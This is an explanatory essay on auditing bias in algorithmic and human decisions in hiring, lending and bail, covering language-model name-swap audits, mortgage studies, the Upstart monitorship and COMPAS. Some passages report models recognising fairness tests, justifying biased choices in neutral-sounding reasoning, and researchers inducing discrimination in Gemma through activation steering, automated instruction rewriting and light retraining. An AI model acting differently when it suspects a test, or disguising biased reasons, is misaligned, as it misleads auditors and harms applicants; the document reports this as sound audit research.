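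The most recent audits have found very little bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reports on five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which answered 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to check that their method could find bias. It recovered the large disparities well but not the smallest.

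Two months later, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reported little or no bias based on names in four models that assessed 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. It tested names associated with race and ethnicity, and also Indian surnames associated with particular castes, which most American audits ignore.

### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased than older ones, but the audits also addressed different questions, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

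A University of Washington release, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), described a study in which three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These results are very unlike those of Gaebler and colleagues. Roy and colleagues classify the study as an audit of retrieval, in which software searches a pile of CVs for those that best match a job description. That is a different task from deciding whether to interview someone. The 85% also counts every case in which a white-associated name came out ahead, even by a tiny margin.

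Realistic detail in a bias test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias in a simple test that instructed models not to discriminate. The researchers then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under the same instructions not to discriminate, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they justified these decisions in neutral-sounding terms, much as a biased recruiter might.

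Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts, so their results do not show whether current models would still treat names equally if the prompt included a real company's careers page. Somebody could find out in a day or two, which is faster than most open questions about recruiters could be answered.

The wording of the job posting may also affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models that anyone can download. Postings that used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition and competitiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, and language that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white ones. But the main cause was a label stating the candidate's group. Real CVs rarely include one, so the effect of a name alone could be much smaller.

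Another problem with audits that ask a model to compare candidates is that the order of the CVs can matter more than who wrote them. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of its comparisons between a man and a woman, but chose whichever candidate was in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the men first could therefore get almost any result. Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller advantage for the first candidate in current models, but it was still about as large as any effect of race or sex in their rankings, or larger.

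They also found that models can usually identify an obvious test. When they showed a model four identical applications under names from four racial groups, and later asked what the request was for, it described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also ranked candidates equally when their applications differed only in a hobby. With applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a test only about 2% of the time, so those comparisons are more informative. Recruiters can also suspect a test, which is why Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to the same job.

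Auditors also make mistakes. At one point Vohra and Ravikiran's figures seemed to show that rewording the instructions biased the models against Black applicants. But the two groups had been assigned different applications in that part of the study, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers looked only at comparable applications. They could check this because they had every input and output on file.

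### The model is only part of the product

Employers configure a model before it assesses applicants, and Roy and colleagues argue that an audit has to cover the whole configured system, including the screening rules, the instructions to the model, the format of its answer and who may make exceptions. They tried six formats, including pass or fail, a score and a comparison of two candidates, and found that scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. Two employers could therefore use the same model on the same applicants and get different shortlists.

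The pass mark alone can change the result of a bias test. Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios at three pass marks, using the ratings GPT-3.5 had given the real Texas applicants. Black applicants did better than white applicants at a pass mark of 5, worse at 4, and almost the same at 3. The estimates were imprecise, but the direction of the difference depended on the pass mark, which the employer would choose, not the developer.

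A cutoff can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a noticeable difference in outcomes, because many applicants score close to it. An and colleagues estimated that with a pass mark of 80 out of 100, which about 35% of applicants would reach, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.3-point penalty would cut a Black man's chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points. A vendor that tests only average scores could reasonably consider a 0.3-point difference negligible.

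A more basic limitation of swapping names is that it can miss a proxy, just as it would have missed the deduction for career gaps. Gaebler and colleagues point out that software that deletes the name before scoring a CV will pass the test perfectly but may still respond to other signs of race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their CVs and added membership of an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models' decisions still showed racial bias.

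Many hiring systems also have no single maker. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes systems that combine a parser (a program that turns a CV into database fields), a ranking model and a filter, often from different companies. The vendors control their own components but see little of how employers use them. Employers choose the settings but cannot inspect the algorithms. Job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed have no duty to share the applicant data they hold, which an auditor may need.

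A hiring system can discriminate even when each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose a parser leaves the length of a job blank when a CV gives years but no months, as people with career gaps may prefer to do. A ranking model from another company treats the blank as no experience, and the employer rejects anyone with less than two years of experience. The parser has copied the dates correctly, the ranking model does not use names, and the employer's minimum is the same for everyone. Yet if one group has more career gaps, the system will reject more of its members, including people with ten years in the job.

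Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. They reviewed research and regulations but did not measure working systems, and their claim seems too strong. If the vendors agreed, the employer could run pairs of test applications through the live system and read the results before any recruiter saw them. These tests would catch the fault in the example if somebody thought to vary the dates as well as the names. Even if nobody did, the impact ratio among real applicants might reveal a problem.

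Finding the component responsible would take longer, because the employer would have to change one part at a time, with help from companies that might not want the answer found. The results would also go out of date, since vendors update parsers and retrain models on their own schedules. New York City's bias-audit law requires a yearly audit, but Sharma and Molamohammadi note that it is unclear which of the connected parts count as the tool.

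An outsider can still apply through the employer's website, as Kline and colleagues did, which tests the software and the recruiters together. They found that racial gaps varied little between the outside companies that powered the firms' hiring websites, so screening software probably did not explain why some firms discriminated more than others. They ran their study before recruiters could paste CVs into ChatGPT. But an outsider sees only who gets a call, and cannot send the same CV under two names without raising suspicion, so she still needs thousands of applications. Kline and colleagues also had to leave some firms out of the later rounds because new technical barriers on the firms' job sites blocked their fictitious applicants.

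## Are credit models easier to check than loan officers?

Researchers can study millions of real American mortgage decisions instead of inventing applications, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report their decision on each application, along with the applicant's race. But the public records contain less than the lender knew about each applicant, and economists have argued for more than thirty years about what the missing information would show.

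### What outsiders could learn about loan officers

Early figures showed lenders refusing Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories, debts and the size of each loan relative to the value of the property. Munnell, Browne and two colleagues at the Boston Fed collected this information for Boston and published the results in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992). Minority applicants did have weaker credit histories and heavier debts on average. After allowing for such differences, lenders still refused minority applicants about 1.6 times as often as white ones, down from 2.7 times.

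The remaining gap could reflect discrimination or something else that loan officers saw and the economists did not. For example, if officers refuse people whose income they cannot verify, and more minority applicants are paid in cash, those refusals will appear to be due to race unless the data record verification. Adjusting for more facts can also hide discrimination. If an officer helps only white applicants sort out their debts before they apply, adjusting for debt hides part of the effect of his discrimination.

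Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) had a better check in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* because their confidential data included recommendations from automated underwriting systems that do not use race. Recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. The automated recommendations also revealed risks missing from the researchers' data, which explained at least part of the remaining gap. *The role of race in mortgage application denials*, another recent paper, puts the gap between Black and white applicants at 2.9 percentage points after adjustment, which is large given that lenders refused only 3.8% of applications overall.

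These studies describe a market and provide very little evidence about any one officer. If an officer refuses 16% of his 20 applications a year from Black customers instead of 10%, he turns down about three people instead of two.

Paired testing comes closer to checking an individual loan officer. Two testers, one Black and one white, visit the same branch with matching invented finances and ask about a mortgage. Each records what the staff offered and asked, and whether anyone called back. The testers stop before applying, because lying on a mortgage application is a federal crime. The method can catch an officer who discourages people from applying, which lending records would miss, but it cannot show whose applications he would have refused.

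One pair of visits proves little, since the officer may just have been tired in the afternoon. Suppose he treats one tester in each pair better than the other. If race made no difference, the chance of the white tester doing better in all of six pairs would be 1 in 64, so that result would be good evidence against him. But if he favours the white tester 60% of the time, an investigator needs about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the officer would surely notice he was being tested before then.

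### Did automation narrow the gaps?

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided the need for much of the missing information. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many US mortgages against default. Their fee depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The lender bears little of the credit risk, so that risk cannot justify different interest rates for two borrowers with the same fee.

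Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more than others of equivalent risk. Bartlett and colleagues estimate the total extra cost at over $450 million a year. In the 2019 working paper, the gap on home purchase loans was 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points), or about $200 a year on a $250,000 loan.

Fintech lenders, which take applications online and process them largely by software, had much the same gaps in interest rates as other lenders on these loans, though their gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of the working paper, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. This result is less certain than the one on interest rates, because a lender may reject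 an application for reasons unrelated to default, such as missing documents.

So automation seems to have reduced some gaps, more clearly in approvals than in prices. Researchers could measure the gaps with or without automation, since they used the same records and method for both kinds of lender.

More accurate models may even widen the gaps in price. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on US mortgages to predict default with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning, then simulated the rates lenders would charge. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning, and rates became more unequal between groups and within them. But in a summary for VoxEU, the researchers add that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a mortgage.

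A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose an old model gives 100 borrowers, 50 from each of two groups, the same 5% risk of default. A more flexible model separates them into 60 with a 2% risk and 40 with a 9.5% risk. If 35 of the safer borrowers are in Group A and 25 are in Group B, then 70% of Group A will pay less but only half of Group B will. The average predicted risk falls to 4.25% for Group A and rises to 5.75% for Group B, though group membership was never an input to the model. Yet a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 4% would reject all 100 borrowers under the old model and lend to 25 people in Group B under the new one.

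### Testing a model that ignores race

The Boston method is of little use for auditing a model like this. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that an auditor who adjusts for every input to a race-blind model will correctly find that race had no effect of its own. The model may still misjudge the risk of a whole group.

Coots and colleagues instead compared profits, using a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much.

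The researchers applied the test to 79,251 personal loans that a fintech platform made in 2019 without human involvement. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform therefore undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk.

The researchers could look for the cause because they had the platform's inputs. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but barely improved how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. It would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Lenders may not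 use race or sex this way, because that would be disparate treatment.

The profit test needs only data on repayments and borrowers' groups, so a bank could also apply it to its loan officers, given enough loans. But nobody could rebuild an officer's judgment from his inputs to find out where it went wrong. The test also has a serious gap, because it covers only people who got loans. A lender could reject minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass.

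### Guessing an applicant's race

Outside mortgages, US law generally bars lenders from recording race, so auditors have to infer it, whether a person or a program made the decision. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines surname and address using Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The method assumes that, within each group, a surname says nothing about where a person lives. In this invented case, 45% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and 50% are white:

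| Group | Share of people with the surname | Number living in the area, per 100,000 of the group nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.45 | 6 | 2.70 | 82% |
| White | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 15% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |

The last column divides each product by the products' total, 3.30. If the same applicant moved to an area with 1 in 100,000 of the country's Black people and 4 in 100,000 of its white people, the probability that he is Black would fall to 18%. The method is therefore likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas, and they may differ financially from Black people who live elsewhere.

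Auditors who estimate race as a probability often count an applicant as, say, 0.82 of a Black person and 0.15 of a white one, which can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 100 each have a 20% chance, everyone else is white, and these probabilities are right on average. A lender approves half of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones, so the true impact ratio is 0.625. It approves 56 people from the first group and 74 from the second. The weighted approval rates are then 59.6% for Black applicants and 70.4% for white ones, a ratio of about 0.85. The lender would appear to pass the four-fifths test even though it fails. Coots and colleagues accept that their figures may understate the disparities for this reason.

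### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar applicants from elsewhere. The lenders it criticised included Upstart, an online platform whose machine-learning model uses data on education. Upstart disputed the findings but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

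The monitor of Upstart's lending model found no good evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model formed internally. It also found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for looking further. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) describes the search for a less discriminatory alternative that this finding prompted.

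The monitor's team retrained Upstart's model many times, leaving out different combinations of inputs and varying the settings that control training. They measured each version's accuracy and disparities, and rejected any version that created a new disparity for another group. Nobody could test a loan officer this way, because it would mean retraining the same person hundreds of times.

Among the candidates, Model 2 narrowed the gap for Black applicants but was 4.8 points worse on Upstart's measure of error, whose details are confidential. Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90 but was 15.3 points worse on the same measure. The monitor considered Model 2 good enough and would not have recommended Model 4.

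Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to decide whether a fairer model was accurate enough. Upstart ran the old and new models on the same portions of data and compared their errors directly. The monitor estimated how far the old model's average error might vary on fresh data, which was about 10 points either way with 68% probability. It would accept any fairer model whose average error fell within that range, reasoning that Upstart already tolerated this much uncertainty.

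Upstart's comparison is better at detecting whether one model is more accurate, because much of the noise affects both models and cancels out. But a real difference can be too small to matter. The weakness of the monitor's range is that it depends on how much testing the company does. With 15 portions of data instead of 5, the range would shrink to about 5 points and Model 2 would only just have qualified, even though Upstart's investors would be no less tolerant of error.

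The monitor also had more direct evidence. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This is encouraging, although the team had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's inputs. However, a rough estimate suggested Model 2 would cut lenders' and investors' expected profits by 3.6%. That estimate assumed the old model's predictions were correct, and neither model had learned from applicants Upstart refused who would have repaid.

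Upstart had already updated its model before the monitor finished. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), the company had adopted nearly all the recommendations but not the monitor's standard for accuracy. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the original model's accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, and the testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart had opened its model voluntarily, and the monitor could not make the company accept its standard. A court might have settled the point, but a 2026 change to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has since cut back disparate-impact claims under that act.

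### What a refusal letter tells the applicant

European law can give people a right to an explanation of an automated credit score. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Lenders give these reasons in a letter called an adverse-action notice.

Lenders that use a scorecard find the reasons for a denial by subtraction. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history, 10 for debts and 15 for time in her job. Applicants who barely pass score 35, 20 and 18 on average. She falls short by 15, 10 and 3, so the letter gives payment history as the main reason and debts as the next. The official commentary on Regulation B also allows lenders to compare her with all applicants. If their averages are 27, 24 and 17, her shortfalls are 7, 14 and 2, and debts become the main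 reason. Both letters would be accurate, but they might lead her to work on different things.

A learned model may have no separate points to subtract. The lender can instead replace one input at a time with a typical value and see how much the score rises, or average that effect over many combinations of the other inputs. When inputs work together, these methods have to divide the effect between them. If a model refuses people only when they have both a new job and high debts, changing either would reverse the decision, so neither is the sole reason for the refusal.

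A lender can also get the reasons wrong through carelessness. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, whose allegations Earnest denies, employees chose reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors in the company's models, including certain facts about education. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to explain the refusal without knowing why the underwriting model had refused the applicant.

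The same case shows how people and models leave different evidence. According to the office, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations until 2018, and the company had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. An underwriter might, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Investigators learned about the underwriters' doubts and biases from internal messages, but in the scorecard they could point to a particular input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, which they alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest itself had not tested its models for disparate impact. The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce its staff's arbitrary decisions.

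Earnest agreed to stop using that input, test its models every year and keep each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. It must also use interpretable models and be able to check every reason its letters give. Under those conditions, an applicant could learn more from a model's letter than from a loan officer's, because somebody could compare the stated reason with the calculation.

An officer's stated reason is much harder to check. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) describes a federal order against Citibank for giving inaccurate reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that the bank's staff had refused people with Armenian-sounding surnames and made up other reasons for the refusals.

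### Language models as underwriters

Audits of language models in lending use the same name-swapping method as audits in hiring. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an early one by Bowen and colleagues, who varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that telling the models not to be biased may be a simple remedy. In hiring, however, Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions could fail when the test included realistic details about an employer, so a lender should test the remedy with its own documents.

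Newer audits, including Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of lending and hiring, have found smaller gaps or none. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both groups.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, could then record the model's internal activity for each pair, because anyone can download the model. The average difference between Black and white names grew through most of its 48 layers, even though it had no effect on the decisions. When they multiplied that difference and added it back at a sensitive middle layer, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in some tests. In Gemma, pushing approved white applicants towards the "Black" pattern produced refusals,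 while pushing Black applicants towards the "white" pattern had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the push on Black applicants had the larger effect.

This does not show that Gemma would treat borrowers unfairly in ordinary use. The researchers amplified the difference by up to 40 times, which no lender would do by accident. But they also biased the model in more ordinary ways. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions until Gemma disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names, although the instructions contained no explicit request to do so. Retraining fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer had a similar effect. A lender that rewrites its instructions or retrains the model therefore cannot rely on an audit of the earlier version.

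## Are bail risk scores easier to check than judges?

In most American courts, a judge sees each defendant soon after arrest and decides whether he can go home until his trial. Investigators can test a recruiter for discrimination by sending him fictitious applicants, but Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that such experiments are not feasible when the decision is made face to face and the stakes are this high. But the judge has a narrow legal task, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, usually meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

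Selective labels also leave a gap in a judge's record. The record shows when a defendant she released misses court, but not when a defendant she jailed would have turned up. A judge who jails far too many people may therefore have an excellent record, since she releases only the safest defendants.

### Judging by the people who went free

One way to work around the gap is to look only at the people a judge released. If the Black defendants she released commit less misconduct than the white defendants she released, she probably held the Black defendants to a stricter standard. Economists call this an outcome test, and comparing lending profits between groups is a version of it.

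The test can fail badly when the groups differ in risk. Suppose a judge releases white defendants with a risk of misconduct of up to 30%, but Black defendants only up to 20%. She releases 100 white defendants, of whom 90 have a 5% risk and 10 have a 25% risk, so about 7 commit misconduct. She also releases 100 Black defendants who all have a 15% risk, and about 15 commit misconduct. The outcome test would suggest that she favours Black defendants, even though she holds them to a stricter standard. The test fails because it averages over everyone she released, while her double standard affects only borderline cases.

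The outcome test can also suggest discrimination where there is none. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a hypothetical lender who approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. In the example, 71% of the borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other, so the lender seems to have been tougher on the first group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzes 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that this problem can mislead researchers in practice too.

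Gaebler and Goel propose trusting the outcome test only when a cruder comparison agrees with it. Applied to bail, their rule would find discrimination against a group if judges release a smaller share of its members than of other defendants, and the members they release commit less misconduct than other released defendants. They prove that such a finding is correct if the chance that a person belongs to the group steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. This condition roughly held in the data they checked on borrowers, law students, defendants and police stops.

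However, the two comparisons often disagree. In the New York City cases that Arnold and colleagues studied, from 2008 to 2013, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. But the Black defendants they released were 6.6 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than the white defendants they released. The outcome test alone would suggest bias against white defendants, and the combined rule would give no answer.

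### What a very lenient judge would show

Arnold and colleagues learned more from the New York records because the city assigns judges to shifts on a rotating schedule. Within a given courtroom and shift, defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance, so the judges see similar people. If one judge released almost everybody, misconduct among her defendants would show how risky the whole pool was, including the kind of people her stricter colleagues jailed.

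No judge is quite that lenient, so for each race the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Their preferred version, which gives the smallest estimate of discrimination, implies that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released.

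Those two figures are enough to fill the gap in the records. The table gives a rough version of the calculation, without the researchers' adjustments for court and time.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and committed no misconduct | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Would commit no misconduct if everyone went free | 65.4 | 56.4 |
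| Would commit misconduct if everyone went free | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Share released of those who would commit no misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Share released of those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often, both among defendants who would go on to commit misconduct and among those who wouldn't, so the difference in risk can't explain the whole gap. After adjustment for court and time, the gap in release rates is 6.8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of it, or 62%, to disparate impact, a term they use broadly to cover both prejudice and reliance on neutral facts, such as a criminal record, that may reflect biased policing.

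The estimate assumes that judges were assigned at random and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient of them. The second assumption is more doubtful, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the finding. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the disparity would disappear only if 51.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct. The difference in risk between the two groups would then be 17 percentage points, nearly twice the estimated 9.

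By this measure, about 87% of the judges treated Black defendants worse. A judge's result in the first half of her cases explained about 29% of the variation in results for the second half, so it was a real but imperfect guide. These findings required data on 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The records identified the judges only by anonymous codes, so a defendant could not have used the study to find out about the judge who jailed him.

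### A model on paper

Near-random assignment also lets researchers compare judges with a model without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on bail cases from New York City. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter ones release 80. The researchers can take the 90, whose behaviour is on record, and set aside the ten that the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the stricter judges released, the model chose better than those judges did.

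In one simulation, following the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The reduction in jailing is harder to establish than the reduction in crime, because it requires estimating how people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as violence in particular, though the simulated gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime. The larger limitation is that the simulation replaced the judges, so it could not show what they would do if given the model's advice.

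### How journalists audited COMPAS

By then, many courts were using simpler scores. One was COMPAS, from the company Northpointe (now Equivant). It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions that defendants answer or that staff fill in from criminal records. The questions leave out race but include whether a parent ever went to prison.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said Northpointe's risk score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe gave the journalists the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations, so they could not use the rerun test. A Wisconsin defendant challenged this kind of secrecy in *State v. Loomis*.

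They could still compare scores with what happened later. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its journalists chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found matching errors in 3.75%. They then counted who had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

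The table treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", as the journalists did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the score's errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe replied that the score was not biased, because a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either group. Both sides' figures were broadly right.

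Auditing Broward's judges this way would have been harder. A judge records a decision but no estimate of risk, and nobody can observe how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. An investigator can check a score against the behavior of some of the people it rated dangerous, because judges released many of them anyway. That evidence is still incomplete, since the ones released may be safer than the ones jailed.

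The data were public, so other people could also check the journalists' work. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, while correctly dropping everyone else with scores that recent. The mistake raised the reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly affected the error rates at the centre of the dispute, because those are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

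### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the standards used by ProPublica and Northpointe conflict whenever two groups reoffend at different rates. Call the share of a group that reoffends *p*. Precision is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then:

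false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both groups. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 50% reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people. The other 200 are non-reoffenders, so the false-positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

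In another group of 1,000, 30% reoffend. The score flags 300 people as high-risk, including 180 of the 300 who reoffend. The other 120 are among the 700 who don't, a false-positive rate of 17%. People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in this one, even though the label indicates the same chance of reoffending in both.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Unless it predicted perfectly, a score with equal precision for both groups therefore had to have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. A county could balance the errors by using a different cutoff for each race, but that would be disparate treatment, and the risk label would then mean something different for each group.

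The formula also works for human decisions. The New York figures imply that about 61% of the white defendants whom judges jailed would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 67% of the Black defendants. By Northpointe's standard, then, the judges were not too hard on Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they compare defendants who would have behaved the same way, which is close to ProPublica's standard.

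So an auditor has to choose a standard before she can call a judge or a score biased. Northpointe's standard suits a judge who wants to know what a defendant's score means. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble is better served by ProPublica's, which tells him how likely he was to get a high-risk score. ProPublica's standard seems closer to what people usually mean by fairness, but even a well-made score does badly on it if the groups' recorded rates differ.

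Those recorded rates may be unfair because they are based on arrests, not crimes. Suppose 60% of each group reoffend, but police arrest five in six of the reoffenders in one group and only half in the other. The recorded rates would be 50% and 30%, as in the worked example. An auditor who had only the arrest records could not tell that the groups had reoffended at the same rate.

### What judges did with the scores

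Judges decide whom to jail, and they are usually free to ignore a risk score. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), citing work by Megan Stevenson, describes a 2011 Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default but let judges override that default.

The economist Alex Albright used a June 2011 change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the study, judges already saw the scores before the change. Afterward they also received recommendations, but only for cases with scores below a cutoff. Defendants just above and just below the cutoff had similar scores, so if judges treated them very differently, the recommendation was probably the reason.

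Albright found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in these marginal cases. As McKay (2025) puts it in *Who decides?*, judges changed their decisions even when the predictions had not changed. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If the defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that she followed the advice.

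*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon went back to normal, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. Voters can hold judges accountable by removing them, but here the pressure seems to have made judges follow the algorithm more often without improving their decisions.

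Most judges do worse than the algorithm when they depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to use a pretrial risk score. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however skilled she is, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how people held in jail would have behaved if released.

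Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. These comparisons assume that preventing misconduct was the judges' only legitimate aim. That is the legal standard, but some judges may see the job differently.

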